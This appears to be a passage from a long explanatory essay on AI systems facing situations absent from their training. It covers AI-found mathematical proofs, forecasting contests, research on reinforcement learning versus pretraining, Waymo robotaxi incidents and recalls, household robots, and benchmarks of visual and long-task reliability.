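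Gasarch holds that AI is combining known ideas, and that current language models probably cannot come up with new ones. The gadget counts against this view, but not decisively. Any mathematical object can be broken down into older ones, so "combining known ideas" can describe nearly every proof ever written. The phrase is informative only when someone can name the ideas that were combined. For Unique Games, those ideas include the theorem that grew out of the 2018 work, but nobody has yet pointed to an earlier version of the code.

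### Borrowed methods in other proofs

Most of the other well-studied results look more like recombination. Xie's survey covers 38 of the 372 problems, chosen for their prominence. It repeatedly describes results that apply an established theorem in a field where the survey found no earlier use of it.

The proof about Thompson's group F is a clear example. Mathematicians had asked since 1979 whether this group is amenable, which roughly means that one can take averages over it that its own operations leave unchanged. The AI proof shows in five pages that F is not amenable. It relies on a 1983 theorem that one can map a ball in infinite-dimensional space into itself so that every point moves by at least a set amount, without stretching distances by more than a fixed factor. Neither the question nor the theorem was obscure, but Xie's search found no one who had used the theorem to settle the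 question.

Some mathematicians recognized their own work in solutions by OpenAI's model. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a curved space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. The model used it in two solutions that Sauer called "deeply creative" and thought could hardly be further apart in subject. An earlier AI result concerned how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, the newsletter writer vzocca reports that it combined three bodies of work in a way nobody had before, and that one of them was a technique from number theory with no obvious link to geometry.

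The proofs do not always include citations for earlier work they use. Xie found that one manuscript about charged particles uses an idea close to published work that it never cites, although OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning mentions that work six times. A reader who saw only the manuscript could easily have thought the model invented the idea. Xie also found nothing on the scale of a new foundational theory in any of the 38.

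The history of the Komlós conjecture suggests why some of these problems stayed open for so long. According to the conjecture, one can put a plus or minus sign in front of each vector in any list of vectors of length at most 1 so that no coordinate of the total exceeds a fixed constant, however many vectors and dimensions there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts that the first AI proof was technical and used heavy machinery to reach a constant of about 7.5. Much of the machinery then turned out to be unnecessary, and Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof. The parts of a proof had therefore been available all along, but people had not found the right combination among the many possible ones.

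A model whose main strength is recombining known ideas should struggle when those ideas are not enough. Elliptic curves may be such a case. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 to raise the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and searching longer for record curves cannot show that one exists. But this is only one open question, and lists of what AI could not prove have gone out of date quickly in 2026.

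### Forecasting

Forecasts of future events, unlike proofs, cannot be checked in advance. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares AI systems with people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points.

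On Metaculus's usual scale for yes-or-no questions, one side's lead is

100 × ln(its probability for what happened / the other side's probability)

A lead of 20 points then means giving the actual outcome a probability of about 61 percent when the other side gives it 50. A lead of 0.26 points means giving it 50.1 percent. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that in September AI systems also took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won the contest before.

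These results are good evidence that models can reason about situations that arose after their training, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations. A bot can usually look up the latest news, which fills much of the coverage gap, as the documentation did for rare programming languages. The questions are also usually familiar in kind, and past elections or price movements give a sensible starting estimate. The two sides can also tie because some events are so unpredictable that neither can do much better than that estimate.

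Contests of this type also cannot include an event that no one thought to ask about, because somebody has to write the questions beforehand. The overturned trailer in Marcus's example was dangerous because nobody had prepared the car for it.

### Sutton's argument about discovery

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in 2026 that models trained only to imitate cannot discover anything. In his view, discovery requires variation (producing new candidates), evaluation (judging them) and selection (keeping the better ones).

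The way pretraining works gives this some support. If the training text contains a clumsy proof, the model scores worse for predicting an elegant one. Pretraining doesn't check whether a continuation is true, or favour an idea for being better than the one in the text.

The systems that solve open problems do more than imitate. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes how one of them worked on a question about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Instances of an unreleased Anthropic model ran inside a harness. Some searched for existing ideas and proposed new ones, while others combined ideas, tested them or supervised the rest. Lean then checked the finished proof. This process had all three of Sutton's ingredients, so the proof is not a counterexample to his argument.

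But Sutton's conclusion applies to an imitator working alone. It does not rule out that the imitator's suggestions are useful to a system that can test them. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a pretrained model supplies the variation, and a proof checker can judge and select from its outputs with no further training.

Another reply is that written text records people proposing ideas, checking them and discarding them, so a model that imitates text might learn to do the same. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that almost all of its October results came from a single agent and a single prompt. If so, most of the trying and rejecting happened within one model's own reasoning, though some selection also happened afterwards, when 372 results emerged from about 4,000 attempts. This doesn't show that imitation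 alone is enough, because the model had very probably gone through reinforcement learning as well.

Models also still cannot reliably check their own proofs, which supports Sutton's emphasis on evaluation. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on frontier models. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, all missed by the company's internal review, although the main conclusions survived. In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture from 2022 and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof. A model that produces good ideas but cannot detect when those ideas fail will get much further with a strict external check.

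People sometimes also supply much of the direction. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026) concerns how much a yes-or-no summary of random bits can reveal about a noisy copy of them. A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong found a function that reduced the conjecture to an optimization problem with 14 variables, which gave the proof its overall strategy. The AI divided the problem into regions and developed new arguments and numerical methods for them. The paper credits the AI with the overwhelming majority of the novel ideas, but calls both its contribution and the team's critical.

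### How much credit pretraining deserves

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a pretrained model could already do, pretraining deserves most of the credit for these discoveries. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for something close to this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures, before and after reinforcement learning. As in *Primitives and Paths*, reinforcement learning helped when models had one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up when they had hundreds. The original models often solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning.

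For example, suppose a pretrained model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. Reinforcement learning raises that chance to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second, because it favours an approach that works only on the first.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, average over both problems | 1% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 50% |

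The trained model is far more useful if one can afford a single attempt, but it can now solve fewer kinds of problem.

A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer by chance. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read samples of the reasoning on hard problems and found that the pretrained models had usually produced at least one sound solution. Their results are good evidence about the models and training methods of early 2025, but they cannot establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general, and later training runs were much larger.

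Other experiments have found that it can teach new combinations. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of invented string functions, one at a time, until it could carry out each. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained two functions together. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised, and also longer chains. The ability even carried over to a different type of task, provided that the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to imitate solutions to the same problems had none of these effects. This is a fairly direct comparison of imitation with reward, and it came out as Sutton would expect. (Imitation does not always fail, since the small models that Pruthi and colleagues trained on intermediate steps could follow new chains.)

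The two results are consistent if training only needs to cover the individual steps, which would also explain the results of *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Yuan's model had learned every function before reinforcement learning began but did not routinely chain them.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied the pretraining itself in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They used artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when the practice problems were slightly too hard for it, but did little when they were already easy or far too hard. It could also transfer a way of reasoning to a new kind of setting, but only if pretraining had included some examples of that setting. Transfer worked when these examples made up about 1 percent of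 the data and failed when there were almost none. Pretraining therefore still had to cover the setting, but much less thoroughly than the training distribution argument requires.

Turning these findings into percentages of credit would be a mistake. Suppose reinforcement learning on easier problems raises a pretrained model's chance of writing a certain proof from one in a billion to one in a thousand. A search that checks 1,000 attempts will then probably succeed, though a single attempt will still nearly always fail. The same search would almost never have succeeded before the reinforcement learning. Each part seems nearly indispensable when it is removed, so their shares would add up to far more than 100 percent.

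Some tasks do not require pretraining. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level from the rules alone, without human games. Even random play produces a winner in some games, so it had something to learn from at the start. A network with random weights that typed symbols into Lean would almost never prove anything interesting, though it might make progress if it began with trivial theorems and worked up to harder ones. Nobody has solved a famous open problem that way. The systems that did so in 2026 started from models that had learned the existing literature, very probably including the theorem from 2018.

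## Cars and robots in situations absent from their training

Driving became the standard example of the training distribution argument for two reasons. A car in an unfamiliar situation gets one attempt, often with only a second or two to decide, whereas a system that proves theorems can make a thousand attempts and discard the failures. Unusual events on the road are also common as a group, even though each one is unlikely.

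### How much driving it takes to see most things once

Suppose that unusual road events fall into four groups, each with ten times as many kinds of event as the group before, and each kind ten times as rare. If a kind of event happens once every g miles on average, the chance that a fleet meets it at least once in m miles is

1 − e^(−m/g)

The table applies this to 220 million miles. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives this as the approximate distance its robotaxis had driven without a human driver by the end of March 2026. (Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company.)

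| Kinds of event | Each kind happens once every | Share of kinds met in 220 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million miles | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 million miles | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100 million miles | 89% |
| 100,000 | 1 billion miles | 20% |

Each group produces one event every 10,000 miles, so a car meets something unusual every 2,500 miles. After 220 million miles, the fleet has met 27 percent of the kinds of event, and it still meets a new kind about every 11,000 miles. It would need about 590 million miles to meet half the kinds and 2.2 billion to meet 90 percent. Each tenfold increase in driving covers roughly one more group, much as each tenfold increase in pictures added a similar amount to CLIP's accuracy.

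These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that meeting one kind of event does not prepare a car for any other. Suppose instead that the rarest kinds fall into sets of ten similar ones, and that meeting any one prepares the car for the other nine. The fleet would then meet an event it was unprepared for only every 45,000 miles. So the amount of driving needed depends heavily on whether a network treats an overturned trailer as something new or as one more large obstacle.

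### A power cut and a queue of questions

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and blocked traffic, which looked like a clear example of how a neural network behaves in a situation absent from its training.

Waymo gave a different explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote workers to confirm their choices. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind.

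Delays grow quickly when cars send questions faster than remote staff can answer them. If staff can answer 10 questions a minute and 15 arrive, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the last of them will wait another half an hour. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks also failed, and warns that hundreds of stopped cars could be dangerous in an earthquake or fire. Stanford CIS, an internet policy centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is hard to solve if remote staff treat each car separately.

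The main cause was therefore a cautious rule that failed when many cars followed it at once. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem. Still, Waymo needed the rule only because it did not fully trust the cars to decide alone.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. School buses are common, so these cases are not part of the long tail of rare situations.

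Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August, Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting behind or beside a bus as holding the bus up, and the car moved. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. The software had detected the bus and the need to stop, so the failure was in its reasoning. The update had broken a skill that the cars previously had.

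Most of the incidents that regulators know of happened after Waymo finished installing a correction in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. NHTSA is now investigating whether the correction was adequate. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

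At least one of the later incidents had a different cause, the car's reliance on a remote worker's wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so, and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

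### Floods, roadworks and police

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in. The error was apparently in the car's response rather than its perception, since it slowed down when it should have stopped. Waymo's first remedy was to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. According to SFist (2026), Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas about two weeks after the recall because of extreme weather and further trouble with floods.

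Failures at freeway roadworks have been harder to fix. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that in the May cases the software had prioritized avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the roadworks, or both. The Phoenix cases look like a coverage gap, at least for those signs. The Bay Area cases may combine a coverage gap with a reasoning gap, but the filing does not separate the two.

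Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, although none of these incidents had caused a collision or injury. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy.

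Roadworks are also common, but the arrangement of cones, signs, barriers and machines varies so much that a car may have encountered thousands of sites and still face a new combination. The failures after the June update suggest that Waymo had corrected how the cars handled particular arrangements without giving them a dependable general rule against entering a closed lane. Nobody outside the company can check this against the training data.

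Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports the incident most like Marcus's trailer, which happened on 6 November. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves across all the lanes with its lights on to slow everyone down. A Waymo car tried to overtake, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused on first encountering a traffic break, but working out from context that the police did not want to race. The Waymo car seems to have lacked either experience of traffic breaks or the ability to infer what the police wanted.

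A second recall in November concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal before something blocked its view of the officer. The car had interpreted the signal correctly, so it may have failed to retain an instruction that still applied.

### The crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars have a very good crash record. Waymo calculates that over its 220 million miles, its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

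One limit of this record is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo bases its human benchmarks on surface streets, so they are of little use for judging freeway driving, where the trouble with roadworks arose. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison, since the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles would mean only two or three in 220 million.

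Crash statistics also leave out some failures that appear in incident reports. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or blocks a street in a power cut, adds nothing to the crash figures. Most human crashes involve familiar dangers such as speed, drink and inattention, so a car that handles those well can be much safer than people overall, even if it is worse than people at interpreting a traffic break.

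Waymo also keeps its cars out of situations they handle badly by closing flooded areas or freeways to them. The crash record therefore reflects the network combined with its maps, remote staff and operating restrictions. It shows that a company can run a safe service before its cars have met most kinds of event, but it doesn't show that the network can handle all of them alone.

### Pretrained models and generated scenes

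The incident reports do not show how much broad pretraining the cars' software had received, but Waymo described its general approach in December 2025. One part of the system combines the sensor readings quickly, and another, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets scenes that need wider knowledge. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and a model that has learned about fire from the web could prompt the car to turn round even though the road beside the fire might be physically clear. The web has many descriptions and pictures of burning vehicles, which are rare in driving records.

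Pretraining can also supply rare events for practice. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change, so it can generate events that never happened. In February 2026 Waymo announced one based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. Waymo's model produces matching camera images and laser measurements, and its demonstrations included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street. In the invented example above, a fleet must drive a billion miles on average to meet one of the rarest events, but a world model could produce a thousand variations of that event in a day.

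Two months later, in April, a Waymo car drove into the real flood that led to the recall. The public record does not show whether Waymo had used generated floods to train the software in that car. The car had detected the water but drove on, so generated scenes would have helped only if the training had also penalized driving on. Generated scenes can also train the wrong behavior if the world model inaccurately simulates the effect of deep water on a car.

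NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It used a pretrained video model to turn recorded drives into new versions with different weather and lighting. Adding these to the training data improved the detection of lanes and other vehicles, including in rare conditions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) is a driving model that writes a short explanation before it chooses a path. On difficult cases, it planned up to 12 percent more accurately than a version that produced only the path, and in simulation it left the road 35 percent less often. That comparison measures the value of reasoning, not of pretraining. Neither study shows how often a car on a public road would avoid mistakes like those in the recalls.

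### Why robots have so little to learn from

Training data is scarcer for robots that handle objects than for cars. Developers of language models can copy text that people have already put on the web. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person almost 120,000 years to read at four tokens a second. To record a robot folding a towel, someone usually has to steer the robot through the job in real time. The web has plenty of videos of people folding towels, but they don't show how hard each finger pressed, and a robot's gripper differs from a human hand. Simulators help with walking, but they are less accurate for cloth, liquids and food.

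Developers therefore start with a model pretrained on pictures and text from the web, and then train it on robot data. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), one such model, produces a robot's movements as strings of tokens, the same way it produces words. In tests with new objects, backgrounds and surroundings, it succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for an earlier robot model without such pretraining.

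The RT-2 team also trained versions of the same 5-billion-weight network in different ways. The version that started from random weights succeeded in 9 percent of the unfamiliar tests, and the version that started from web pretraining succeeded in 42 percent. Both used the same robot data, so the comparison isolates the effect of pretraining better than most experiments do. But RT-2 did not learn new movements from the web. It could pick out objects absent from its robot data, but could move them only in ways that the data had demonstrated.

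### Homes the robot had never entered

The company Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 (2025), a model for wheeled robots with two arms, on about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes. These recordings supplied only 2.4 percent of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other kinds of robots, laboratory tasks and web data, such as pictures with captions or questions. The robots then put dishes in the sink, tidied clothes away and made beds in three real homes that were absent from the training data.

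To find out how many homes the model needed, the researchers trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock-up homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes, so about a hundred homes were enough for these tasks. Similarly, models in the regression experiments handled distant tasks once their training covered a wide enough range.

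Besides a variety of homes, the model needed data from other robots and the web to perform well. When the researchers left out both sources, it did much worse, even if its training included the test homes. When they removed only the web data, the score for whole household tasks barely changed, but the model became clearly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. Web data seems to have helped mainly with recognizing what an instruction referred to, as with RT-2, while data from other robots helped with the movements.

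The tasks were familiar, so the π0.5 evaluation tested how well the robot handled new rooms and objects more than whether it could learn new skills. The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. Sometimes it opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. The trouble with handles suggests that the training data didn't cover enough kinds of handles. The repeated opening looks more like a reliability problem, because the robot could operate the drawer.

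### New movements in 2026

Videos show how a movement unfolds, which pictures and captions rarely do. NVIDIA's DreamZero (February 2026) therefore starts from a model pretrained to generate video. It predicts both the next moments of the scene and the movements that would produce them. In tests on real robots, it did more than twice as well on new tasks and in new surroundings as leading models built on pictures and text. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots doing the unseen tasks, without their motor commands, improved its results on those tasks by a relative 42 percent. DreamZero goes beyond RT-2, since some of its knowledge of movement apparently came from video.

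Doubling a robot's score does not mean that it usually finishes the job, though, because the original score may have been low and researchers often give partial credit for progress. A household robot also cannot discard its failures as a theorem prover can. Its occasional mistakes add up over a long job, as they did for the menu of twenty dishes, unless it can notice a dropped plate or a jammed drawer and recover.

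## Simple images and long jobs: failures that remain in frontier models

Frontier language models are still unreliable on some questions that most people find easy, and on long jobs in which one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. Systems can be unreliable even in familiar situations, so it is not obvious that novelty has much to do with either problem.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

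Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on the 544 short questions in Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to the journalist Hamza Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

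The researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models available in the spring, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. The scores therefore measure how models do on questions that at least one model had already got wrong, not how often models fail at easy questions in general.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. Two measures then describe repeated attempts:

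pass@k = chance that at least one of k attempts is right = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = chance that all k attempts are right = p^k

For p = 0.9 and four attempts, pass@4 is 99.99 percent and pass^4 is 65.6 percent. The exam's main measure extends this to a whole family, whose four questions may have different success rates:

family pass^4 = chance that all four attempts at all four questions are right = p₁⁴ × p₂⁴ × p₃⁴ × p₄⁴

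Family pass^4 requires 16 right answers in a row, so a model with a 0.9 chance of answering each question correctly scores 18.5 percent. Family pass@4 measures whether a model can solve a family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate these measures from a sample. Faisal reports that each model answered each question six times. The usual estimate of pass^4 is the share of all possible sets of four of those answers that contain no mistake. If one of the six answers is wrong, 5 of the 15 possible sets contain no mistake, so the estimate for that question is 33 percent.

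The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt and solved every family at least once, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8 percent. The gap ranged from 7.6 points for the best of the 18 models to 80.1 points for the worst.

These results are better than independent errors would produce. If a model had the same success rate on every question, getting 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right would give a family pass^4 of only 52 to 72 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 percent of single attempts right, which would predict a family pass^4 of 70 percent, but it scored 92.4 percent. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in a few families. For example, a model that never errs on 92 percent of families and gets 72.5 percent of answers right in the rest would average 97.8 percent on single attempts and have a family pass^4 of about 92 percent.

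So Astra is dependable on most kinds of easy question and erratic on a few. This is better for users than errors spread evenly across all kinds, if they can find out which kinds are unreliable.

People also make mistakes on these questions. At least three of four human raters had to answer each seed correctly, and Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8 percent on one attempt. The best models scored higher, although their scores also cover the variants. A person who got each answer right 90.8 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only 21 percent of the time. People's errors probably cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but people can't be assumed to score 100.

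### Miscounted mugs and misread words

Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects another 23 percent, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 questions, or 58 percent, so the models erred at least about twice as often on questions with pictures as on those without.

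Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This may be because a model turns a picture into lists of numbers before it reasons about it. If those numbers do not record which mugs are steaming, a longer chain of thought cannot recover that information.

Looking at the image again does not always help either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models three times on each of 161 questions about scientific images and gave them tools for inspecting the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored almost the same (60 versus 59 percent). The top scorer, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of the questions correctly all three times. These questions require scientific knowledge as well as perception, so they are less direct evidence about perception.

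In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate what people can simply see. They kept a question only if three adults independently gave the same correct answer within 60 seconds. They removed questions that a model could answer without the picture or that required specialist knowledge. They then tested eight models on the remaining 2,876 questions, counting a question as solved if any of three attempts was correct (pass@3). The table compares two OpenAI models released about two months apart.

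| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 10.7 | 27.5 |
| Reading the content of text | 137 | 16.8 | 45.3 |
| Following a line | 25 | 28.0 | 84.0 |
| Recognizing shapes | 247 | 61.9 | 89.9 |
| All 21 abilities | 2,876 | 37.2 | 65.6 |

Astra had the highest overall score of the eight models, and no model beat its 27.5 percent on counting. A question counted as correct if a model answered it correctly in at least one of three attempts, so inconsistency cannot explain most of these failures. Astra got about a third of the questions wrong in all three attempts.

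But the researchers had also removed questions that models found too easy, and they did not say which models they used or how many questions they dropped. The scores therefore overstate how often models misjudge ordinary pictures. The human reviewers could zoom in on the originals, while some models, though not these two, received resized images. One example in the paper requires counting 106 rings of the same colour, which seems to conflict with a rule against questions that need extensive manual counting.

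Two of the wrong answers suggest different causes. In one picture, a speech bubble contains the letters "cirto". Four models answered "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts. The bubble's jagged shape suggests shouting, so the models gave a word that fit the picture instead of the letters shown. McCoy and colleagues found the same bias when models decoded messages. For the 106 rings, the four models' totals ranged from 16 to 171, and Astra alone gave 56, 78 and 121. The models described counting region by region, but the spread of totals suggests that they had not located the individual rings.

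Models can also be consistently wrong about what a scene means. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of library shelves and asks whether two more white books would fit. There are gaps for them, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered that there was too little space, three times each. (Another of its examples is less convincing. It counts "the lower-left side" of a painting as wrong because the answer is "the bottom edge".)

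The web has countless pictures of mugs, rings and books, so these failures don't look like an ordinary coverage gap. There may be a narrower gap, because captions often leave out background objects and rarely state how many mugs in a picture are not steaming, so training on them gives a model little practice in exact counting. The questions also require little reasoning. Experimenters could test this by giving a model an accurate written description of each picture. If it then answered correctly, the trouble would lie in getting information out of the picture. Su and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that this is the cause, because a model may also misunderstand the question, reason badly or lose a point through a marking error.

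Whatever the cause, these weaknesses are not permanent. One sign is the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in the table. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a page of benchmark results, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 45 percent at reading specialized charts and GPT-6 Astra scores 71 percent.

### Jobs that take hours or days

Professional jobs combine many fairly routine steps. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), from Dawn Song's group at the University of California, Berkeley, contains more than 1,000 such jobs in 55 fields, developed with over 250 industry experts. In June, models fully passed less than 1 percent of its hardest tier on average. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that popular models scored below 25 percent on what appears to be the same test. GPT-6 Astra, which played ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly, came out in September, so these figures may already be well out of date.

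A full pass is also a strict standard, because small error rates add up over many requirements, as they did for the menu of twenty dishes. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long computer tasks, counts a task as passed only if the agent earns at least 95 percent of the available reward. It also reports the average reward, which helps distinguish an agent that nearly finishes from one that never starts.

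Missing knowledge can also contribute to these failures. New code for a company's private system has to fit software that is unlikely to be described on the web. This leaves a gap in the model's training coverage, although an agent can read the existing code once it starts work.

Comparing a long job with its parts, as in the card-game example, can show how length itself affects performance. If an agent does worse on the whole job than expected from its results on the parts, the short tests may have missed something, such as a tendency to forget early decisions. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) is about this difference between long tests and matched short ones.

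How agents compare with people also depends on how much time they have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems from 2024. With two hours, agents scored four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours in total, the experts scored twice as high as agents. The 2024 agents produced something useful quickly but gained less from more time. Today's agents can work for much longer, so the point at which people overtake them has probably moved.

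An agent that notices its mistakes can survive a long job even if it makes many. The same paper describes CUA-Recovery, a test that puts agents in front of 2,250 computer desktops on which something has already gone wrong. The best result for noticing the error was 44 percent. Imagine a job of 100 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake:

| Share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs | Chance of finishing the job |
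|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 44% | 57% |
| 90% | 90% |

The improvement in the last row doesn't require the model to know more about the task or make fewer mistakes. It would matter as much on a completely familiar job as on a new one.

### Weeks in the same workplace

A new employee soon learns that one client wants figures in thousands and that another's invoices always arrive late. No public text contains these facts, so even a broadly pretrained model starts without them. Unless somebody trains it further, it can learn about a workplace only from documents, its own notes and whatever else the harness supplies.

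*Work Agents* (2026) describes three levels of difficulty in long work. An agent may have to connect steps within one context (the text the model can process at once), continue a job after that context is full, or use experience from earlier jobs in later ones. Memory tests such as LongMemEval, which consist of questions about past conversations with a user, mainly measure the second. An agent might still fail at the third if it remembers all of a manager's corrections but repeats the same mistakes in next month's report.

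*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) addresses this more directly with connected professional assignments, where experience from one can help with the next. Scores could rise over such a series without any learning, because later assignments may be easier. Suppose an agent scores 40 percent on the first assignment and 60 percent on the tenth. If a fresh copy without the earlier experience scores 55 percent on the tenth, experience added only 5 points. Comparing the two copies would also separate what the agent learned on the job from what pretraining had already supplied, which a single score cannot do.

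### Weak points that opponents look for

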